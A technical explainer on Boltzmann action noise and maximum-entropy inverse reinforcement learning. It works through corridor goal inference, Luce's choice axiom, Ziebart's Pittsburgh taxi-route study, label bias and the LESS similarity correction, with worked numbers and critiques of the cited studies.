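# Boltzmann action noise as a model of mistakes in sequential decisions

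## Inferring goals from imperfect behaviour

Boltzmann action noise is a model of how people make mistakes when they act in several steps. It assumes that a person knows exactly how good each available action is but chooses at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with an action's value. Psychologists have used it to explain how we read one another's intentions, and in robotics and machine learning it is a standard way to infer what someone wants from what they do. People seldom act perfectly, so anyone who infers a goal from their behaviour needs some account of how their mistakes arise.

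Suppose someone steps out of an office halfway along a corridor with an exit at each end. They take one step west, stop, turn round and take three steps east. They probably want the east exit, but the four steps alone do not determine how sure an observer should be or how to interpret the first step. The observer also needs an error model, an assumption about how behaviour departs from the best behaviour for its goal.

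### The corridor as a decision problem

The squares of the corridor are numbered 1 to 7 from west to east, with exits on 1 and 7 and the office on 4. Such a task is usually described as a Markov decision process, which has states (here the squares), actions (a step west or east), transition probabilities (here every step succeeds) and rewards. Each step has a reward of −0.5 points until the person reaches the exit they want. What happens next depends only on the current square and step, not on how the person got there.

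A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of a person's states and actions. The Q-value of an action is the expected total future reward from taking it and then acting optimally. Each step gives a reward of −0.5. For someone on square 4 who wants the east exit, stepping east means taking three steps in all, so its Q-value is −1.5. Stepping west means taking five, so its Q-value is −2.5. The gap is 1 on every square between the exits, because a wrong step has to be undone, which adds two steps to the route.

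Inverse reinforcement learning is the reverse of planning, which derives actions from rewards. An observer sees the actions and infers the reward function behind them. When the observer only has to choose among a fixed list of possible goals, as here, the task is called goal inference.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". If the walker's behaviour is assumed to be optimal, a walker who wants the east exit steps west with probability zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability of the observed actions under that goal, so a single step west reduces the probability of the east exit to zero, and later steps east cannot raise it. When the walker then turns round, the probability of the west exit also falls to zero, because an optimal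 walker who wanted that exit would never turn back. Both goals now have probability zero, so the observer has to divide by zero to normalise the posterior.

An observer cannot always explain behaviour by considering more possible rewards. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) shows three short routes through mazes that no optimal policy could produce under any fixed pair of rewards for the two destinations. To explain these routes, the observer's model has to allow for mistakes.

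### The Boltzmann formula and one Bayesian update

The Boltzmann formula allows for them by giving every action some probability:

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ available in state s. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the person favours better actions. At β = 0 the person chooses uniformly at random, and as β goes to infinity the probability of taking the best action approaches 1. If only two actions are available and their values differ by 1, the person takes the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^−β).

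The observer of the corridor needs only that number. Suppose β = 1 and the observer starts with even odds on the two exits. Someone who wants the east exit steps west with probability 0.27, and someone who wants the west exit does so with probability 0.73. After the first step, which is west, the probability that the person wants the east exit is therefore 0.27. The step back east returns it to 0.5, and the next two steps east raise it to 0.73 and then 0.88.

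| β | Probability of the better action | Probability of the east exit after the step west | Probability of the east exit after all four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.998 |

An observer who assumes a high β is more wrong after the first step and more certain after the last. Assuming a low β is safer early on but gives good evidence less weight.

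The meaning of β depends on the units of reward. Only the product βQ enters the formula, so tripling every reward at β = 1 gives the same behaviour as β = 3, and a β of 2 in one experiment need not mean the same as a β of 2 in another. The order of the steps also does not affect the inference. The odds on the east exit are exp(β × (steps east − steps west)), so at β = 1 a person who walks two steps east and then one step west has a 0.73 probability of heading for the east exit, the same as the first walker after one step west and two steps east. Most of us would judge the second person differently, because they have just turned away from that exit.

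### From choices between options to choices between actions

The formula is older than its use on sequences of actions. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce published *Individual Choice Behavior*, which proposed an axiom of choice. One consequence is the ratio rule. As Decision Science News describes it, each option has a positive strength, and the chance of picking an option is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. If tea has strength 3 and coffee has strength 1, people choose tea three times in four. Adding juice with strength 4 lowers tea's share to three in eight, but people still choose tea three times as often as coffee. In real choices, this ratio does not always stay constant when an option is added.

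*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) describes the two steps that lead from there to robotics: an option's strength becomes the exponential of its reward, and the options become whole trajectories. This gives the Boltzmann path model, in which a person in effect draws one complete trajectory from all possible ones. Its best-known form comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). Boltzmann action noise instead applies the exponential at each step, to the Q-values of the actions available there.

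Action noise and the path model can disagree even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the left branch of a fork leads straight to the goal and the right branch soon forks again, with all three routes equally good. Under action noise, the person is equally likely to take either branch at each fork, so the left route has probability one half and each right-hand route one quarter. Under the path model, each route has probability one third. The literature does not always distinguish the two models. For example, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, cite the paper by Ziebart and colleagues for action noise.

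*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives the standard statement of action noise as a tool for inferring rewards. It assumes that an expert tries to maximise total reward and follows a stationary policy, one that does not change with time or depend on earlier events. The probability of the recorded behaviour is then the product of the probabilities of the individual actions, each proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. Bayes' rule uses this likelihood to turn a prior over reward functions into a posterior.

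"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" infers a distribution over rewards because behaviour usually fits many of them. In its small example, the expert keeps taking an action that may lead to any of three states, and a high reward at any one of the three would explain that choice. An observer who has to act for the expert can still choose a single policy. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so the policy with the smallest expected loss over the posterior is the optimal policy for the average reward function.

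Ramachandran and Amir tested their Bayesian method on agents that were not Boltzmann choosers. They generated random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and watched two simulated agents. One learned by trial and error, and they kept it from quite reaching the optimal policy. The other maximised reward over slightly fewer steps ahead than the task required. The Bayesian method still recovered both rewards and policies better than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. So a wrong error model can still help an observer, at least when the agent is nearly optimal and the alternative is to assume no mistakes at all.

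### Other reasons for turning back

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) applied the same model to a different question. They asked whether people watching someone act reason as if they were inverting a model of planning. Their opening example is a woman who is walking down a street, suddenly pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may just be erratic, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter.

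They built a model for each explanation, all including Boltzmann noise with parameter β. In the simplest model, the goal stays fixed and every detour is attributed to noise. Another adds a small probability that the goal changes after any action, and a third allows a subgoal on the way to the final one. For comparison, they included a crude rule that takes the goal to be whichever object the latest step points to.

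Sixteen people watched a circle move through a grid with three marked goals and a wall, and rated how likely each goal was whenever the animation paused. Some of the walls had a gap. When the circle went round such a wall, viewers rated the goal in the lower right corner as less likely, since anyone heading there would have used the gap. When the circle then turned towards that corner, they switched to favouring that goal almost at once.

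The fixed-goal model matched people's ratings best at a β of only 0.5, with a correlation of 0.83, while the model with changing goals reached 0.98 at a β of 2. The fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as noise, so fitting it required a low β for every circle, including those that moved straight to their goals. Even then, it gave too much weight to the earlier evidence after a circle turned. In a second experiment, viewers saw the whole path before judging what the circle's goal had been at earlier points. The correlations were 0.58 for the fixed-goal model and 0.95 for the model with changing goals.

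This is strong evidence about what observers assume, but it doesn't show how people err, because the experimenters designed the paths themselves. On most trials in the first experiment, the fixed-goal model also gave answers similar to those of the other models. The crude rule reached 0.97, which suggests that much of the improvement came from dropping old evidence. Still, a person who turns round in the corridor may have corrected a slip or changed their mind, and an observer who can adjust only β must treat both as noise.

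An inefficient route can also be deliberate. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues asked some participants to do a task and others to show a partner how to do it. In a task with coloured tiles, some safe and some costly, participants doing the task took efficient routes. Those showing it wandered through several kinds of safe tile and looped back and forth where two safe colours met, to signal that these were harmless. Those loops are errors if taken as attempts to reach the goal quickly. Yet a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned the rewards better from the showing than from the doing.

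### What the randomness stands for

The exponential formula has at least four readings, and people who use it do not always mention which they have in mind.

The most literal interpretation of the noise is a slip, in which the walker wants the east exit, knows the way, and steps west anyway. This is close to the older psychological tradition, in which choice itself is a matter of chance. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), written for that year's economics prize, traces that tradition to Luce and, before him, to Louis Thurstone.

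Daniel McFadden, who shared the prize, took nearly the opposite view. In his model, travellers choosing between car and bus always take the option with the higher utility. That utility depends partly on things the analyst can observe, such as age and income, and partly on things the analyst cannot. If the hidden parts are independent across options and follow an extreme-value distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a long upper tail, then the share of people who choose each option follows the Boltzmann formula exactly, even though nobody has made a mistake. Perhaps the walker went west to look at a noticeboard, in which case a machine that treats the step as noise misses a real preference.

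Ramachandran and Amir model the observer's uncertainty. They leave open how the expert chooses actions, and describe their parameter as the observer's degree of confidence in the expert's ability to pick good ones. They justify the exponential on practical grounds, saying that it fits their assumptions and "is easy to reason with". Jacob and colleagues mention a more principled justification, that the formula describes the most random policy that earns a given reward.

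The remaining reading treats the randomness as a sensible way to save effort. Economists call the Boltzmann formula "logit", and *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* credits Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay (2015) with a derivation of it. They assume that people do not know what their options are worth, and that finding out reduces their reward in proportion to the uncertainty it removes. If the options look alike beforehand, it is optimal to choose with logit probabilities, where 1/β is the reward lost per unit of uncertainty removed. On this reading, the walker who sets off west has reasonably decided that finding out which way to go was not worth much effort.

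One trip down the corridor is not enough to tell whether the walker stepped west by mistake or because they like the noticeboard. If they like the noticeboard, there is reason to expect another step west tomorrow, and nobody should try to correct that preference, whereas a mistake gives no reason to expect another.

Confusingly, these papers also use the same Greek letters for different quantities. Physicists use the word "temperature" for the amount of randomness, but in these papers a higher temperature sometimes means less randomness.

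| Paper | Rationality parameter | Other uses to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | β | γ is the chance that the goal changes |
| Ramachandran and Amir | α | 1/α is the temperature; γ discounts later rewards |
| Alanqary and colleagues | α | γ is the randomness of the agent's search |
| Ho and colleagues | 1/λ | They call λ an "inverse temperature", though a higher λ means more randomness; α describes how selectively a teacher chooses demonstrations |
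| Jacob and colleagues | β | β is also the agent's planning budget, a limit on how long it searches |

### Four assumptions

Whichever reading one prefers, Boltzmann action noise rests on four assumptions, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

- People compute values correctly. The probabilities depend on the true Q-values, so a person who slips at one step still knows the best continuation at the next. In the version that Ramachandran and Amir use, people even rate each action as though they would never slip again. Alanqary and colleagues point out that this covers only mistakes of execution. Someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for their keys may have slipped. Someone who gets as far as the bus stop before turning back more likely had a bad plan.

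- Errors are independent across steps, given the state. In the corridor at β = 1, five wrong steps in a row have a probability of about 0.0014, or one in 700, because each is a fresh piece of bad luck. For a person who has misremembered where the exit is, the fifth wrong step is hardly less likely than the first.

- Error rates depend only on value gaps. If the better of two actions is ahead by 1, the chance of a mistake is the same in an empty corridor as in a maze with a hundred turnings. Jacob and colleagues object that the formula contains the true value of an action but not the cost of working that value out.

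- Every option counts separately. The denominator adds up all the available actions, however alike they are. Split the step east into two, one along the left wall and one along the right, and at β = 1 the chance that a person who wants the east exit heads the right way rises from 0.73 to 0.84, though nothing about the person or the exits has changed.

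## Taxi routes in Pittsburgh: a case where the noise model works

Ziebart and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Boltzmann path model while trying to learn what drivers look for in a route from GPS records of Pittsburgh taxis. A navigation device could then recommend the routes a good driver would choose, or predict a driver's destination without the driver having to enter it.

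### Too many explanations for the same trips

They described each stretch of road by its features, such as its miles of interstate or the left turn that leads onto it. A route's features are the totals over all its stretches, and its reward is a weighted sum of those totals. The weights express the drivers' preferences. A large negative weight on left turns, for example, means drivers will go a long way round to avoid one. An observer can count the features but has to infer the weights.

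An observer can't reliably learn what the drivers prefer by looking for weights that make their routes optimal. Setting every weight to zero makes all routes equally good, and therefore optimal, but teaches the observer nothing. If the drivers are at all inconsistent, there may be no other weights that make every one of their routes optimal.

In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed matching the drivers' average features instead. If reward is a weighted sum of features, any policy with the same average feature totals as the drivers earns the same average reward, whatever the true weights are. But very different ways of driving can have the same averages. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper on the taxi data, gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both figures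 by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and driving in circles for 136 miles on that trip.

### From average features to an exponential

They resolved the ambiguity with the principle of maximum entropy, which Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Entropy, −Σ P ln P, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Of the distributions that fit the known facts, the observer picks the one with the highest entropy, because any other would favour some outcomes without evidence.

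Suppose three routes to the airport cross zero, one and two bridges, and a driver crosses half a bridge per trip on average. The driver could split trips evenly between the first two routes, or take the first route three times in four and the third route otherwise. Both patterns fit the average, but each excludes a route, which the average alone doesn't justify. The distribution with the highest entropy gives the three routes probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116, so each extra bridge multiplies a route's probability by 0.43.

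The general derivation has three steps. Write f(path) for a path's feature totals and f̃ for the drivers' average.

1. Maximise −Σ P(path) ln P(path), subject to two constraints: Σ P(path) f(path) = f̃, and the probabilities sum to 1.
2. Attach a multiplier to each constraint, θ for the features and λ for the sum, and set the derivative for each path to zero: −ln P(path) − 1 + θ·f(path) + λ = 0.
3. Solve for the probability: P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(θ·f(path)) over all paths.

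The multipliers θ are the reward weights, so θ·f(path) is the reward of the path and the whole formula is the Boltzmann path model. For the airport routes, θ is −0.83 per bridge. The formula has no separate β because scaling the weights has the same effect as changing β.

Ramachandran and Amir chose the exponential for convenience. Here it follows from a set of averages, which is all the observer knows, and the derivation does not describe how a driver thinks.

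### Fitting the weights

The weights that satisfy the constraints are also the ones that make the observed routes most probable. A program can find them by climbing the log-likelihood, which has a simple gradient:

gradient = f̃ − Σ P(path) f(path)

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the observed feature counts minus the counts expected under the current weights. If the bridge weight starts at zero, all three airport routes are equally likely and the expected count is one bridge per trip. The driver averages half a bridge, so the gradient is −0.5. If the program adds the gradient to the weight each time, the weight moves to −0.5, then −0.68, then −0.76, and settles at −0.83, where the expected count is also half a bridge. When transitions are deterministic, the log-likelihood has no false peaks where the program could get stuck.

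A city has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues calculate the expected counts in two passes over the road network. For example, a driver at junction A might want to reach junction B. A direct road has a reward of −2. Another road, with a reward of −1, leads to junction C, where two roads continue to B, each with a reward of −1. All three routes therefore have a total reward of −2.

The backward pass starts at the destination, B, and gives each junction a number Z, the sum of exp(reward) over all routes from that junction to B. Z is 1 at B and 2e⁻¹, or 0.74, at C. At A, the direct road contributes e⁻², or 0.14, and the road to C contributes e⁻¹ × 0.74, or 0.27, for a total of 0.41. The probability that the driver takes a road is its share of that total, one third for the direct road and two thirds for the road to C.

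The forward pass sends one trip out from A in these proportions. One third of it goes straight to B, and the other two thirds go to C and split equally. This gives the expected traffic on every road. Multiplying each road's expected traffic by its features and summing over all roads gives the expected feature counts.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) showed in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the published algorithm computes the expected counts only approximately, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. In their experiments, an exact version learned rewards better.

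### The same model, one step at a time

The backward pass turns a distribution over whole routes into a probability for each turn. The path model is therefore also a step-by-step policy, one that uses a different kind of value. The soft value of a state is

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(s,a))

where Q(s,a) is now the reward of the action plus the soft value of the next state. (Under action noise, Q assumes an optimal continuation.) The probability of an action is exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))). At β = 1, junction C has a soft value of −1 + ln 2, or −0.31. The road from A to C is then worth −1.31 and the direct road −2, and this gap of 0.69 makes the road to C twice as likely.

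Multiplying these probabilities along a route gives back the path model. Each step contributes its reward, plus the soft value of the next state, minus the soft value of the current one. The intermediate soft values cancel, leaving exp(β × (reward of the route − V(start))). *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) proves this for deterministic transitions.

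So a person who draws a whole route at the start is indistinguishable from one who makes a fresh random choice at every junction. As Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) point out in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, earlier actions therefore do not help predict the next one once the current state is known. The path model thus assumes, as action noise does, that errors are independent.

The two models value a junction differently. An optimal value depends only on the best continuation, while a soft value adds a bonus for having several good ones, equal to (ln 2)/β if two are equally good. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) suggests why people might act on something like this bonus. A traveller may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster journey with several changes, because one missed connection would ruin the faster journey.

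The premium can also grow without limit. In the corridor of seven squares, each step has a reward of −0.5, so at β = 1 an extra step multiplies a path's weight by 0.61. But if the walker's only move at the west end is to turn back, the number of ways to wander without reaching the east exit grows by a factor of about 1.80 per step. This growth outweighs the fall in weight, so Z is infinite and the model gives no probabilities. At β = 3 the sum is finite, and the walker steps east from the office with probability 0.947, close to the 0.953 of action noise. Ziebart and colleagues warn that Z can diverge even when every reward is negative. For the taxis, they considered only a fixed class of "reasonably good paths", which made the computation faster and limited the number of loops.

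### Label bias

Under action noise, as in the earlier example of a fork, a driver going from A to B takes the direct road with probability one half and each of the two routes through C with probability one quarter. On the return trip, the driver takes each route with probability one third, because all three roads meet at B and the driver makes a single three-way choice there.

Ziebart and colleagues use an example like this to argue against action noise. Action noise divides probability among the options at each junction separately, so routes through parts of the network with many branches lose probability. This problem is called label bias, a term from models that label the items in a sequence, such as the words of a sentence.

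As a result, the most probable route can be the worst one. If the direct road's reward falls to −2.3, action noise at β = 1 gives it a probability of 0.43 and each of the two better routes 0.29. The path model gives the direct road 0.27 and the others 0.36 each.

Whether this is a fault depends on how people choose. A driver who compares whole routes before setting off has no reason to favour the direct road, but one who decides at each junction might. The path model also has a weakness when several routes are nearly the same.

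### When outcomes are random

The path model needs a correction when one action can lead to several states. The 2008 paper assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour, so it multiplied exp(reward) by the probability of the random outcomes along the path.

Gleave and Toyer show how this can go wrong. A safe route always earns 1, while a shortcut earns 1 half the time and −100 the other half, for an average of −49.5. At β = 1, without discounting, the lucky outcome of the shortcut has half the weight of the safe route, and the unlucky outcome has practically none. The path model therefore predicts that people take the shortcut one time in three and are lucky practically every time, as if they could choose the lucky outcome by giving up ln 2 in reward.

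The error comes from maximising the entropy of the whole path, which includes the randomness of the world as well as the randomness of the person's choices. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the entropy from the world's randomness as "bonus entropy", which makes policies favour places where outcomes are highly random.

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) removed this bonus. It maximised causal entropy, the uncertainty of each action given only what has happened up to that point, because nobody can react to an outcome that has not yet happened. The soft value is defined as before, but Q(s,a) is now the reward plus the average soft value of the possible next states. The shortcut is then worth −49.5 and the safe route 1, so the probability of taking the shortcut falls to about 10⁻²².

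They also proved that, given the average features, this distribution has the smallest worst-case log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what people do. To test the method, they generated five flawed attempts to hover a simulated helicopter by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions. Maximum margin planning, which looks for costs that make the demonstrated behaviour better than any alternative, produced a poor controller because no costs made the flawed flights optimal. The controller based on maximum causal entropy did better than the demonstrations when scored by the true costs.

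Researchers still build on the method. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends it to models of very large populations.

### What the taxi drivers did

Roads are close to deterministic, so the 2008 model was enough for the taxi routes. The researchers gave GPS loggers to 25 Yellow Cab drivers and collected data for 12 weeks, recording more than 100,000 miles over 3,000 hours of driving. The drivers had between one month and 40 years of experience, with a median of nine years, and all had lived in the area for at least 15 years.

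The team fitted the readings to a map with over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them. They divided the record into about 13,000 trips, starting a new one whenever a cab had stood still for long enough. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too full of loops. They used a fifth of the rest to fit the weights and the other 7,403 for testing.

The model had 22 features, which measured the miles driven by road type, speed range and number of lanes, and counted the turns of each kind. It used the same weights for every driver and trip.

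Every model predicted the route of each test trip from its start and destination. The simplest model predicted the fastest route, and another used maximum margin planning. The action noise model made two predictions, its most probable route and the route with the highest reward under the reward function it had learned.

| Model | Average distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% of the distance shared | Average log probability of the real route |
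|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action noise, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action noise, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Boltzmann path model | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The path model was significantly better than every other model on every measure. Its lead over action noise is clearest in the last column. If the logarithms are natural, the difference of 1.06 means the path model gave the drivers' real routes nearly three times as much probability on average. This score is for training trips according to the paper's text, but for withheld trips according to the table's caption. The path model's lead in predicting the route itself was small. It matched 9.9 percentage points more trips than the fastest route did, compared with 7.3 points more for action noise.

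The fastest route is a poor prediction of what drivers choose because they care about more than time. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* cites earlier research in which only 35% of 2,517 routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. In the paper's own survey, 21 students chose between seven routes for a familiar journey under six conditions, such as rush hour or fresh snow. No more than eight students chose the same route under any condition, and 15 changed their route depending on the conditions.

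The share of trips matched rose to 61.0% in a version that added the time of day, the day of the week, traffic reports and a separate feature for each road segment. That version also trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%, so the new features may not explain the whole increase. This version predicted the driver's next turn correctly 93.2% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the best model based on how often drivers had made each turn before.

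The same model can infer a driver's unknown destination. For a driver who has gone from A to B, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each destination by Z(B)/Z(A), where both numbers come from a backward pass for that destination. The ratio is small if going to B first wastes effort on the way to that destination. In one example, a cab heads west, which practically rules out three destinations to the east. Which of the two remaining destinations, both in the west, is more likely depends mostly on how often drivers go to each.

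### The comparison at a larger scale

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) repeats the comparison on a much larger road network, with 200 million states in the full version. In a set of metropolitan areas, the fastest route exactly matched 40.3% of car trips. With rewards that were a weighted sum of features, as in Pittsburgh, action noise and the path model tied at 45.2%. With neural-network rewards and a separate adjustment for individual roads, action noise reached 49.9% and the path model 50.1%. For two-wheelers, action noise was slightly ahead, at 55.5% to 54.9%. Neither model consistently gave higher probability to the real routes.

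The new method in that paper treats the two models as ends of a scale. It uses soft values for a chosen number of steps and assumes the best route after that. One step gives action noise, and an unlimited number gives the path model. The best settings beat both models by less than one percentage point.

The people on these trips were navigating with Google Maps, which showed them a suggested route, so they may have been easier to predict than the cab drivers. Still, the tie suggests that label bias matters less on real roads than the three-route example implies. Learning what drivers care about improved predictions far more than the choice between the two noise models did.

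### Why noise was good enough

Pittsburgh's cab drivers suited a noise model. Most had years of experience, so the assumption that they knew the value of each turn was roughly right. Their errors were also probably small, since even the crude prediction that they would take the fastest route shared 72% of its distance with the route they took. And a driver who makes a wrong turn in a city can usually go round the block and continue to the same destination, so one mistake seldom changes the options available later.

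The data preparation also helped. The researchers discarded trips with too many loops, which probably removed some where the driver was lost. They also considered only reasonably good paths, so the model didn't have to account for very bad ones. The scores are therefore little evidence of how the model would handle serious mistakes.

The researchers also had a modest aim, which was to predict routes. They fitted one set of weights to 25 people, so a driver's habit of avoiding a particular tunnel would count as noise. That would describe the driver poorly, since he will avoid the tunnel again tomorrow, but it matters less for predicting routes across the whole group. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* attributes the remaining variation to influences that the model does not observe. Nearly half of the test trips differed from the path model's prediction by more than a tenth of their distance. Some of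 those drivers may have followed a passenger's instructions, and others may have forgotten a quicker road. The researchers did not need to distinguish these cases to predict routes, and they did not check whether the learned weights were the drivers' true preferences.

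## Three similar paths around an obstacle: how the set of options distorts predictions

The Boltzmann path model did well on the roads of Pittsburgh, but its predictions become distorted when many of the available paths are nearly the same. Bobu and colleagues, who study how robots can learn from people, show this with a single obstacle. One path goes around it on the left and another on the right. Both are equally good, so the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The researchers then add two more paths on the right, close to the existing one and just as good. Each of the four paths now has a probability of 0.25, so the model predicts that half as many people will go left, although nothing about the left path has changed.

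Robot arms routinely face the same problem. An arm can carry a cup along a continuum of paths. Some paths have many others similar to them, while others have few, such as a path that squeezes between two obstacles or bends a joint almost to its limit. The model's predictions then depend on how many similar paths there are as well as on how good each path is, because the model counts every option separately, however alike the options are.

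### Luce's axiom and the red bus

This assumption comes from Luce's axiom, under which the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same whatever other options are available. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If people are equally likely to go left or right when there are two paths, those two paths must still be equally likely when there are four.

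The economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's axiom in 1960 with what became known as the red-bus blue-bus example, which *Debreu's choice model* summarises. Suppose half of all travellers drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. The car should keep its half, and the two buses should share the rest. Under Luce's axiom, each option gets a third, so adding the red bus would make one driver in three switch to a bus.

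The formula fails here because McFadden's derivation requires the unobserved parts of the options' utilities to be independent, and those of the two buses are not. Most of what an analyst can't observe about a bus trip, such as the traveller's wish to read on the way, applies equally to both buses.

*Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives a version with three buses and a train. A traveller choosing between the train and any one of the buses takes the bus 60% of the time. With all four on offer, the traveller takes the train 40% of the time and each bus 20%. No fixed strengths for the four options can produce both results, because the traveller chooses each bus more often than the train in a pair but less often in the full set.

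Their solution, the attribute rule, gives strengths to attributes instead of to options. If "bus" has strength 3 and "train" has strength 2, the traveller first picks "bus" with probability 3/5 or "train" with probability 2/5, then picks evenly among the options that have that attribute. When no two options share an attribute, the rule is the same as Luce's.

### Other ways in which choices break the axiom

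*Sequential Sampling Models of Choice* (Otter, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) reviews three well-documented departures from Luce's axiom. Suppose a driver can take a fast toll road or a slow free one. In the similarity effect, which also occurs in the bus example, a second toll road almost identical to the first draws most of its traffic from the first. In the compromise effect, a third road with middling speed and toll becomes the most popular of the three, although drivers don't prefer it to either of the others when choosing between just two roads.

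In the attraction effect, adding an option makes people more likely to choose a similar but better one. For example, adding a road that is as slow as the free road but charges a small toll makes drivers more likely to take the free road. The Boltzmann formula can't reproduce this for any fixed set of values, because a new option adds to the denominator and so lowers the probability of every existing option.

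Otter and colleagues explain these effects with models in which evidence builds up until there is enough to decide. In a race model, each option has a counter that receives hits at random, and the first counter to reach a threshold wins. With a threshold of one hit, the model gives the Boltzmann formula. Higher thresholds make bad choices rarer. If one option receives hits three times as fast as another, it wins 75% of the time at a threshold of one, 84% at two and 90% at three.

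Decision field theory, a more elaborate model, assumes that attention moves at random between attributes such as speed and price. When a driver thinks about price, both toll roads become less attractive, so they tend to lead at the same moments and split the choices between them. Options also suppress one another, more strongly the more alike they are. In the attraction effect, the inferior road accumulates negative evidence, which the suppressing link turns into a boost for the free road beside it. Suppression takes time to develop, so the theory predicts the attraction effect only when people think for a while before choosing.

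The word "sequential" in this review's title refers to evidence that arrives moment by moment before a single choice. The review has no evidence about plans with several steps, though researchers have cited it against Boltzmann noise in sequential decisions. It is most relevant to the path model, which treats a whole route as one choice.

### Dividing a path's weight by its density

Bobu and colleagues adapted the attribute rule to paths. They call their model LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". For a finite set of paths, it can be written as

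P(path) ∝ exp(R(path)) / Σ s(path, other)

where R is the path's reward and the sum runs over all the paths in the set, including the path itself. The similarity s is highest when two paths have the same features and falls off as a bell curve, exp(−d²/2σ²), with the distance d between their features. The sum therefore measures how densely other paths crowd around this one. If the three right-hand paths are practically identical, each has a density of 3 and the left path has a density of 1. The weights are then 1 for the left path and one third for each right-hand path, which puts the left path back at 0.5.

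The bandwidth σ sets how far apart two paths can be and still count as similar. If σ is so small that each path resembles only itself, or so large that every path resembles every other, all the densities are equal and LESS gives the same answer as Boltzmann. Bobu and colleagues choose σ automatically, by maximising the likelihood of a sample of paths under the density estimate. As printed, their formula counts each path as its own neighbour, which would always push σ to zero, so their program presumably leaves that term out.

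The features matter just as much. A robot that measures only path length can't distinguish left from right when all four paths are equally long. It would give them all the same density, so the probability of the left path would go back to 0.25.

Transport researchers have long used a similar correction. *Path Size Logit route choice models* describes a penalty applied to a route for each link it shares with other routes. The correction works badly when the set includes very long routes that nobody would consider, because links shared with those routes also add to the penalty.

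### Thirty-seven choices on a grid

To test whether Boltzmann or LESS better describes people's behavior, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded three who failed an attention check. Participants saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and were supposed to choose a short path around it from several ready-made ones. In the control trial, there was one good path on each side, and 47.5% of participants chose the left one. A separate group of 37 saw the same grid with two more good paths on the right.

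The control trial accounts for any general preference for one side. Based on its result, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23% of the second group will go left, while LESS predicts 47.5%, the same as before. Fifteen people (41%) went left, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The test treats the predictions as exact, but they come from a control group of only 40 people. Allowing for the uncertainty in both groups, the observed odds are about 1.8 standard errors from the Boltzmann prediction, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The LESS prediction also assumes that people see the three right-hand paths as complete duplicates, which gives a density of 3. A density of about 2.3 would have matched the observed 41%, and any result from 23% to 47.5% would fit some density between 1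 and 3. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted.

The participants compared whole paths that someone else had drawn. The study therefore tests the path model on the kind of choice it describes, but it can't show how people choose when they decide one step at a time.

### Learning from demonstrations

If the Boltzmann model mispredicts people's choices, a robot that uses it to infer rewards from those choices may also get the rewards wrong. The model treats a demonstrated path as weak evidence when many similar paths were available, since the person could have picked any of them, and as strong evidence when few were. LESS largely removes this difference.

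Bobu and colleagues tested this on simulated people who showed a robot how close to pass to two objects. They generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model and used both models to infer the rewards. As expected, each model did better on the demonstrations it had generated. This result favours LESS only if real people behave as LESS predicts.

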